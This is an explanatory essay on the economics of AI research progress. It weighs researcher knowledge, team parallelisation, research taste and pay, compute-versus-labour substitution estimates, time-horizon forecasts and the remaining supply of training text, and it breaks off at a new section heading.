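Here β₀ covers every other reason that ideas get harder to find. When technology advances by 1%, each researcher's breadth of knowledge shrinks by n percent, and each 1% loss of breadth cuts a researcher's output by s percent. If β₀ and λ are both 1, n is 0.5 and s is 0.6, then β is 1.3 and the returns to research, r, fall from 1 to 0.77. Jones acknowledges that growth data alone cannot separate β₀ from the burden, but the remedies differ. Better teaching or an AI system that had read the whole literature would reduce the burden, but neither would bring back ideas that researchers have already used up.

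In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that accelerating technological progress would produce superhuman AI by 2045. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their idea of a "complexity brake", in which the brain's structure becomes harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they thought the software for human-level AI would require understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating an equivalent from scratch, and they considered the first unlikely by 2045.

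In Jones's account, newcomers struggle with how much other people already know, whereas Allen and Greaves expected the subject itself to keep turning out more complicated. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that engineers can model and simulate things they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scanning, and LLMs were developed differently, but his reply has held up better than Allen and Greaves's argument. Developers built LLMs without a detailed theory of the brain, and they still have no detailed theory of the models. A weaker version of the complexity brake may still apply to them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from one component depends on the others around it, so a model with more parts gives researchers more combinations to test.

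### Counting authors and references

*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests for a burden of knowledge in AI. Its author collected 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, published between 1983 and 2023, and 1,422 preprints from 2012 onwards that had more than 15 citations. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose over time, and they rose faster among the preprints.

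The author first called this good evidence that the burden is rising. A commenter objected that universities now expect graduate students to write more papers, and collaborating is one way to do so. The commenter also suspected that papers had multiplied faster than researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find, but had no figures at hand. The author then conceded that the original wording was too strong and said the results had only slightly updated an existing belief.

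That concession was right, because neither count isolates how much a researcher has to know. AI teams also grow because large training runs need people to prepare data and keep thousands of chips working, which would happen even if nobody had more to learn. Reference lists grow when there are more papers to cite and better tools for finding them, and authors need not master everything they cite. The two counts may also measure different things. In the patents Jones studied, larger teams tended to cite fewer earlier patents directly, even though the full citation trees behind their patents were usually larger.

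The choice of preprints is also a problem, because a paper from 2023 had little time to collect 15 citations. The recent papers in the sample are therefore probably unusually prominent, and prominent papers may come from larger teams. The post also doesn't measure specialisation or the age at which researchers start to contribute, which is the evidence that made Jones's case persuasive.

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues linked publication records to US census data on employment to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. They found that industry increasingly attracts younger researchers. This would be surprising if people needed ever longer training to be useful, but it may mostly reflect whom companies recruit and who is willing to leave a university.

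Jones described how a scientific revolution can simplify a field and leave newcomers with less to learn. The switch to Transformers probably did this to some extent in AI. A new researcher can now use much the same network design for text or images, and can skip most of what specialists once knew about LSTMs. The burden of knowledge is a reasonable explanation for part of β in older industries, but nobody has shown that it is rising in AI.

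### What more researchers add

Larger teams also lose some of their added effort to duplication. If λ is 0.5 and staff are the only input, doubling the staff raises the pace of progress by only 41%. Doubling the pace takes four times the staff, and increasing it tenfold takes 100 times the staff.

Such losses can arise when researchers unknowingly repeat each other's experiments. Suppose that 100 experiments look equally promising and each researcher independently picks one at random. A hundred researchers will try about 63 different experiments, 200 will try about 87, and 400 will try about 98. The first doubling adds 37% to the number of experiments tried, close to the 41% above, but the second adds only 13%. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty make a similar assumption in their "apple-picking" model of AI research, which Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes.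 In that model, the value of one more researcher of the same quality falls exponentially as the team grows.

Real researchers do consult one another, and a manager could give each of the first 100 a different experiment. Coordination is harder between companies, which hide their results from each other. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. As more of the field works in secret, rivals probably repeat more of each other's experiments, so λ may be lower for the whole industry than for any one laboratory.

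Coordination doesn't remove the limit in the example either. Once 100 researchers are running all 100 experiments, another 100 researchers have nothing useful to do until some results come in. A fixed λ leaves out this kind of limit because it implies that a developer can reach any pace of progress by adding enough effort. Forecasts of what happens once AI systems do the research, such as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), usually use a fixed λ.

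Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

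He therefore adds an input that the usual models lack, which he calls parallelisation technology. It includes everything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer, this technology or the researchers and equipment, limits the amount of useful research. An accurate simulator of the factory's assembly line would count, because it would let engineers test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

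Adding researchers speeds up AI research only so far, partly because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose an improvement takes three rounds of two-week training runs, and each round depends on the results of the one before. A laboratory with ten times the researchers and chips can pursue ten such improvements at once, but each still takes six weeks. If every improvement also builds on the last, the laboratory can complete at most eight in a year. Faster chips would shorten this time, but more chips would not. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) similarly argues that extra money speeds up a crash programme to build advanced AI less if teams must solve problems in sequence or if tests are slow to give results.

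The rest of the limit comes from coordinating people. Researchers have to avoid redundant plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Automated researchers could do some of this more easily, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and immediately share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model also share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

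Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has historically improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers and equipment to matter more than this ceiling, and he does not claim that AI laboratories have already reached it. He warns about a future in which automation multiplies the number of researchers very quickly. If parallelisation technology keeps up with them, the usual forecasts stand. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than the technology being researched improves, progress still accelerates, but more gradually. If it improves even more slowly, growth may settle at a higher but constant rate.

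In Trammell's model, AI research on fixed inputs can speed itself up only if r exceeds 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees accelerating progress. Forecasters also need to know how fast the ceiling on parallel work rises. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied this, so his argument makes forecasts more uncertain but does not yet support slower ones.

### Choosing what to test

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean good judgement about which ideas to test and how to test them. It includes guessing which gains in small models will hold in large ones. The optimiser experiments by Wen and colleagues showed how easily small tests can mislead researchers about this. Some researchers are known for "yolo runs", large training runs that combine many ambitious changes based on intuition. Most people would test each change separately.

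Companies pay heavily for people they believe have this ability. In Epoch AI's essay on superstar researchers, Anson Ho estimates that the most sought-after earn over $30 million a year, while most of their colleagues at leading laboratories earn about $1 million and a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000. Meta allegedly offered packages worth $100 million to recruit researchers from OpenAI. Ho's figures are rough and come partly from news reports, but the census data confirm that the gap between industry and academic pay has widened. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the difference in 2001.

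The best AI researchers earn hundreds of times as much as a postdoc. If pay matched ability, AI progress might well depend on a few exceptional minds. Ho argues that the gap in ability could be much smaller than the gap in pay because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a big market and several less able people cannot replace that person. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

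AI research meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Laboratories also have too little compute to test everything, which makes it hard to replace good judgement with more staff. Ho imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two insights.

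The value of the superstar in this example depends on what experiments cost. At a success rate of two in ten, the very good researcher needs 15 experiments to get three insights, five more than the superstar. If each experiment costs $100,000, the superstar saves the laboratory $500,000. If each costs $10 million, the same difference in ability saves $50 million.

High pay therefore has two possible explanations. Good ideas may be so scarce that laboratories compete for the few people who have them. Or ideas may be plentiful but expensive to test, so that laboratories pay for people who waste fewer tests, and high salaries result from scarce compute. Sutskever's remark that there are more companies than ideas supports the first explanation, while the researchers who told interviewers that having ideas is the easy part support the second. A large fall in the price of experiments would help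 to settle the question, because top pay should stay high if good ideas are scarce, but the premium for judgement should shrink if testing is the constraint.

Rising pay for AI researchers does not show whether human design capacity limits progress, because developers' revenue, compute budgets and experiments all grew at the same time. Akcigit and colleagues found that the growing pay premium coincided with more researchers joining large, established firms. Those firms can afford bigger experiments, which make researchers' judgement more valuable, but they also have more customers for any given improvement, which could raise pay too.

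Some of the money may be for things other than judgement. Top researchers know the results of costly experiments that competitors haven't run, so a company that hires one may be paying for knowledge produced with a rival's compute. Many also manage teams, and laboratories that see themselves in a race for an enormous prize will pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning. Ho adds that the companies may be wrong about how much researcher quality matters. Nobody has a good way to check, because tests such as METR's RE-Bench use small, isolated tasks, unlike projects with millions of lines of code and vague goals.

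Better judgement can also improve results only so far when the number of experiments is fixed. A researcher who succeeds in two experiments out of ten could improve at most fivefold by choosing perfectly, unless the successful experiments also yielded more valuable insights. A lower success rate leaves more room for improvement, but developers don't publish their success rates.

Comparing laboratories with very different budgets might show how far talent can make up for compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026). Yet Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only seven months on average since 2023 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Good judgement may partly explain the short lag, but followers can also copy published methods and train on the outputs of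 better models. The lag therefore doesn't show that talented researchers could have made the same discoveries first with a tenth of the compute.

### Inputs that grew together

AI developers have added staff and compute at the same time, and capability has risen with both, so the same threefold yearly progress gave an r of 1.29 with staff as the only input and 0.85 with compute as the only input. Both fit the record equally well. Doubling staff once would eventually make efficiency about 2.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been if staff drove all the progress, but would have no effect if compute did.

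Meta's recruitment drive was sudden, but it doesn't clearly test the effect of talent, because any improvement could have come from the new researchers, their equipment or both. Spending on equipment by the largest data-centre owners has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to the same list from Epoch AI, so Meta's new researchers had more to work with than their predecessors did.

Researchers' salaries also do not settle whether researchers or compute limit progress. Compute accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, so if high spending identified the limiting input, it would point more strongly to compute. Researchers and compute also make each other more valuable. A laboratory that triples its compute has more to lose from a badly chosen experiment and should pay more for judgement, even if its researchers are no better and good ideas are no rarer.

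The evidence supports the claim that good researchers are valuable and that adding more of them brings smaller gains, but it does not show that people have become the main limit on AI progress. A laboratory could test this directly by giving teams of different sizes the same compute, and teams of the same size different amounts of compute. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments on research inputs in a November 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI, arguing that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise.

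Trammell suggests a cheaper experiment with AI agents. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The results might not carry over to people, though, because human colleagues differ from one another far more than copies of a model do.

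## Whether compute is the binding constraint

If human researchers are not the main limit on AI progress, the leading alternative is compute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave an early version of this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Chess researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and special hardware. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton observes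 that building in human knowledge always helps at first, then stops helping and can even hold back further progress. He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they work as if their compute were fixed, although it grows enormously in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives only limited support to today's argument that compute is the binding constraint. All of his cases come from decades in which compute kept getting cheaper, and he accepts that with constant compute, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. He explains which ideas succeed while compute grows, but not how fast algorithms would improve if it stopped growing. People also had to invent search and learning, the methods he favors, and the Transformer, which fits his pattern well because its advantage over older networks grew with scale. Sutton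 writes about the compute used to train and run a system, whereas the current dispute is mostly about the compute researchers need for experiments.

### Where the research budget goes

Developers use far more compute on working out how to build a model than on building it. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only part of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in all. It estimated that the runs that produced released models cost about $500 million.

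That last figure is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining the low values gives about $130 million, and combining the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. Even the high estimate is less than a quarter of the total. Some of the rest paid for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released, rather than for experiments in the narrow sense.

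Two Chinese developers have since disclosed their spending in order to sell shares to the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI:

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | $216 million (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 12.3% |
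| MiniMax | $141 million (late 2024 to late 2025) | 22.6% |

About 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute went to a single video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. The table also shows shares of spending rather than of operations performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs and wait between tests.

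Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Followers may still need a lot of testing to make a known idea work on their own machines, but three companies are too few to tell.

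OpenAI's spending on experiments seems to have grown even when its final training runs did not. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, while the company's spending on research and development compute was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Developers think experiments are worth paying for, but compute limits progress only if more or better researchers could not make the same progress with fewer experiments.

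### How well labour replaces experiments

Economists often describe how well one input replaces another with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With K for experimental compute and L for research labour, whether human or AI, research effort is:

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ is the importance of compute at the starting point, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will increase its compute per researcher by about 5% when σ is 0.5 and by about 20% when σ is 2. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and each input keeps a fixed share of spending.

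Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights. A laboratory then adds research labour, perhaps by running AI researchers, but gets no more compute for experiments. Its research effort grows as follows:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| ×10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| ×100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| ×1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

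At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). This is like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Ten times the labour cuts the thinking time to a tenth, so the project takes 55% as long and the laboratory gets 1.8 times as much done. Even if thinking took no time, the waiting would limit the gain to twofold.

The first row shows why σ is so hard to measure. When labour doubles, the three cases give 1.33, 1.41 and 1.46, differences that messy data could easily obscure. When labour increases a thousandfold, the highest result is more than a hundred times the lowest.

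When σ is low, either compute or labour can be the scarce input. With equal weights, multiplying either one by ten while holding the other fixed would multiply effort by only 1.8. OpenAI's compute has grown faster than its staff, so a low σ applied to raw compute would suggest that labour has become scarcer. Compute becomes the bottleneck if research labour suddenly grows much faster, as it might once AI systems do the research, or if each useful experiment needs more and more compute.

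Cunningham and colleagues note that too little compute for training runs, or for running AI researchers, could also hold back progress. These shortages need separate models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, takes a σ of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Its σ describes how well research tasks substitute for one another, not how well labour replaces experiments.

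### Four laboratories and two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the only direct estimate for AI research of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of an arithmetic operation fell dramatically relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labour replace each other easily, the laboratories should have responded by using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ from how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

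They estimated σ in two ways. The first treats all research compute alike, regardless of how large frontier models have become. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so it measures research compute as a multiple of training compute. The first method gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour very good substitutes. The second gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

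The difference between the price of chips and the price of experiments explains the contradiction. Suppose that an arithmetic operation becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. Raw compute is now ten times cheaper relative to labour. But an experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest run costs ten times as much as before, because it needs a hundred times as many operations. If laboratories then spend a larger share of their budgets on compute, they are either switching to an input that became cheaper, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes, or continuing to buy one that became more expensive because they can't do without it, as they would if the two were complements.

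Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the methods:

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict laboratories' wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe all the results as qualitatively similar. That overstates the similarity for raw compute, because an elasticity of 0.89 is slightly below 1, which makes labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. Calculating compute prices differently is enough to remove the evidence that labour can easily replace compute.

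The second column depends on the weakest data, although it looks more stable. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data is therefore constant, so research compute adds no information of its own to the second estimate. That estimate depends on how staff numbers moved with relative wages after accounting for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

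It might have changed a great deal. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's other research and development compute cost about nine times as much as its final training runs in 2024, not a third as much. Neither an error of the same size every year nor a constant difference between companies would affect σ, but a gradual shift towards experiments would.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between their two answers. They consider the data for the first method better, but point out that if raw compute were the right measure, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the result. Their study shows that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

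### Whether small experiments are enough

Before this estimate existed, forecasters borrowed σ from other industries. Epoch AI argued that limited compute would probably stop a software-driven acceleration early, and cited as an example Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would limit research to about five times its starting pace however much labour a laboratory added. Epoch AI said that no good estimate existed for AI research and offered the figure only as an indication.

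Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress without more hardware. He calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to that idea but thinks the borrowed figures exaggerate it. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but forecasters apply them to changes of many orders of magnitude. They also tend to measure short-run effects, and longer-run estimates are higher, possibly because firms eventually find production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

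Manufacturing data also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Ho and Whitfill, in their 2025 newsletter for Epoch AI, are less sure that intelligence supports the case for acceleration. Nobody knows whether one researcher who is twice as clever is worth two ordinary ones. And if the goal is more intelligent systems rather than more efficient ones, intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute.

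Davidson's most important argument is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips, so the number of experiments it can run grows along with its number of AI researchers. Byrnes tentatively estimates that better software and data made it about a hundred times cheaper for Karpathy's nanochat to match GPT-2. An earlier report from Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

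This works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithmic progress raises the productivity of experiments and of the largest training run by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Ho and Whitfill also think that finding improvements might require experiments close to the frontier. The gains from new optimisers shrink with scale and the advantage of Transformers grows, which supports this view because a researcher with only small models would have misjudged both.

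Davidson anticipated this reply. He says that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a good argument against a σ close to zero but a weaker one against a moderately low σ, because laboratories hired many more researchers over the same period, who could have made up for some of the missing experiments. The world's total supply is also an imperfect guide to what a leading laboratory can do. OpenAI's research and development budget in 2024 would have paid for about ten times its final training runs.

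He also argues from the maximum speed that each value of σ implies. Estimates from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. The second column below gives the limits he calculates for equal weights, and the third gives the limits if compute has a weight of two thirds, its approximate share of OpenAI's research spending:

| σ | Maximum speed with equal weights | Maximum speed with two thirds on compute |
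|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Davidson considers it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up algorithmic progress less than tenfold, and he doubts the limit is below thirtyfold, because they could stop unpromising experiments early, design better ones and optimise every part of the software. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But this conclusion depends on the equal weights and on an intuition about a situation nobody has seen. With two thirds of the weight on compute, the bottom of his range would limit progress to about eight times its present speed, which he considers implausible. Someone who shares his intuition would therefore raise σ further, while someone who trusts the economic estimates would expect a tighter bottleneck than he does. Davidson says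 a sceptic could reasonably accept a low maximum speed.

His last argument is that the CES function models research as limited by its weakest link, when there may be several independent routes to better AI. Researchers might learn from small experiments, improve the software around a finished model, or have models generate better training data, and a shortage of compute would have to block all of these routes to stop progress. This is a reason to expect a higher σ in the long run, but it does not show that any of them would produce enough progress without large experiments.

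Davidson thinks compute bottlenecks probably won't matter much early in an acceleration but could well stop it later. He puts the chance at 10–40% that AI systems could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. The early stage may be short, though. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about 10-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 32-fold at a σ of 1, so the bottleneck would already remove two thirds of the gain.

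### Returns when only labour grows

Estimates of the returns to research, r, usually come from periods when researchers and compute grew together. Ho and Whitfill argue that these estimates are too high for a future in which AI systems multiply research labour but experimental compute stays fixed. To correct for this, they assume a σ of 1 and give compute a weight of about two thirds. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, which is a third of a doubling. It therefore buys only a third as many doublings of efficiency:

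r with fixed compute = (1 − γ) × r

Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and their estimate for computer vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42. Another estimate, based on OpenAI's staff and compute, falls from about 0.95 to 0.32. All three are below the critical value of 1, although the top of the range for language models would fall from 3.21 to about 1.07, which is still above it.

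The size of the cut depends on the weight of compute, which Ho and Whitfill infer from spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Adding employee stock, counting only research staff and using a broader measure of research spending raises it to about 75%. The cut is about 2.4-fold at 59% and fourfold at 75%. Inferring the weight from spending assumes competitive markets, which Nvidia's dominance in AI chips makes doubtful.

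The result also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually replace compute, and the penalty disappears in the long run. If it is below 1, the correction is too small, because compute limits how far effort can grow. Ho and Whitfill's value of 1 is a reasonable compromise between the only direct estimates, 2.58 and roughly zero, but it is not itself a measured value.

The penalty would also be smaller if, as Davidson argues, experiments need less compute as algorithms become more efficient. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles both the number of useful experiments and the number of AI researchers, the original r applies. If it multiplies useful experiments by only 1.41, or half a doubling, effort rises by 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or two thirds of a doubling. The language model estimate would then be 1.26 instead of 0.63. So whether r is above or below 1 could depend solely on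 how the dispute over near-frontier experiments is resolved.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle these questions. A laboratory could randomly give researchers different compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. The budgets would have to differ widely, since a twofold difference produces almost the same result whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Other experiments would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If most did, researchers could rely on small tests, and compute would be less of a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much of the measured progress came from better data.

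Testing ideas at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do the most informative experiments. An alternative that needs less compute is to look at who made past discoveries. If most came from the laboratories with the most compute, compute is probably the main constraint, and if they came from the same few people wherever those people worked, talent probably is. But the best researchers tend to move to the laboratories with the most compute, so the two patterns may be hard to separate.

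### If compute grew more slowly

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That rate of growth will be hard to maintain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that continued scaling would require the world to build AI computing capacity faster than it does now. This would take dramatic economic changes, since capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

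To forecast the delays from a slowdown around 2028, Whitfill and colleagues combined the effects of compute on training and on research:

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

Here e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Its estimated value, based on the Llama and Qwen models, is 0.454, so doubling training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.37. If r is 0.95 and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, time horizons should grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the rate observed for OpenAI's models.

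Slower compute growth reduces both terms in the brackets. If compute growth halves, time horizons double every 14 months instead of every seven. Getting from a one-week to a one-month horizon takes about two doublings, so it would take about 28 months instead of 14. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens during the slow period. For the same reason, delays are longer at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

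In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add the human researchers that their main model leaves out. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. They seem to have swapped the weights, giving about two thirds to labour while citing Ho and Whitfill, who gave two thirds to compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, the slowdown would be about 47%, so the apparent mistake makes little difference.

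AI systems that do research could make a much bigger difference. About half of the modelled growth comes directly from larger training runs and about half from algorithms. If AI systems kept algorithmic progress at its old pace, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, METR predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the loss. METR also considered substantial automation of AI research likely once time horizons reached tens of hours.

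The delays could also be longer than in the main forecast. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening at the top of their Llama and Qwen results, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The forecast is very uncertain, because a slight bend in the data for two model families can add five years to the delay.

However, time horizons have recently grown faster than the seven-month doubling behind the forecast. METR's updated figures, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses, give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. If that pace held, eight doublings would take just under three years, and AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in late 2027, before the projected slowdown in OpenAI's compute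 begins.

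## Whether data is the binding constraint

Extra compute is useful only if a developer has data to train on. The supply of human-written text is limited, and Sutskever expects text-prediction training to run out of it. Data could also limit progress more gradually. Public text teaches some skills poorly, such as working for hours with a company's files and software, so someone has to make examples or practice tasks that teach them. This data has no fixed limit, but it takes time and money to produce.

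### How much text is left

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of the stock of public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for using it more than once. By extending the growth of training sets and compute, the paper projects that language models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval). If developers follow the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the text is enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which the paper projects for 2028.

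Many developers use more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. Meta gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about ten times the recommended amount. If everyone used five times as much, the stock of text would last until 2027, and at 100 times it would have run out in 2025.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's October report on its newest models, lists 30 trillion training tokens for the larger model and 48 trillion for the smaller one, including images and sound. Each total is between a tenth and a sixth of the estimated stock. But by the usual formula, the larger model took less than 10^25 operations to train, and much bigger training runs could need far more text.

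Earlier forecasts predicted a shortage too soon. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than such hand-picked collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* showed that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it another two- to fivefold. Together these findings raised the estimate to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens, close to the present figure. The usable stock therefore depends partly on research into how to use it, although repeating text eventually stops helping.

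Running out of text would not stop progress immediately, because developers could keep making models larger while the text stayed the same. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger model shrinks the term with N but not the term with D, which makes up about 55% of the reducible loss when a developer splits compute optimally. Even an infinitely large model would therefore remove only the other 45%, an improvement that would take about 50 times the compute if text were unlimited. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that larger models could gain at most the equivalent of about 100 times the compute before performance levels off.

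They think progress beyond 2030 will require new methods, such as training on AI-generated text, learning from images and other kinds of data, or learning more from each token. They expect these efforts to succeed because a shortage would attract much more investment. That reasoning is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the methods will work. By 2024, AI-generated text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming.

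### Better text or better learners

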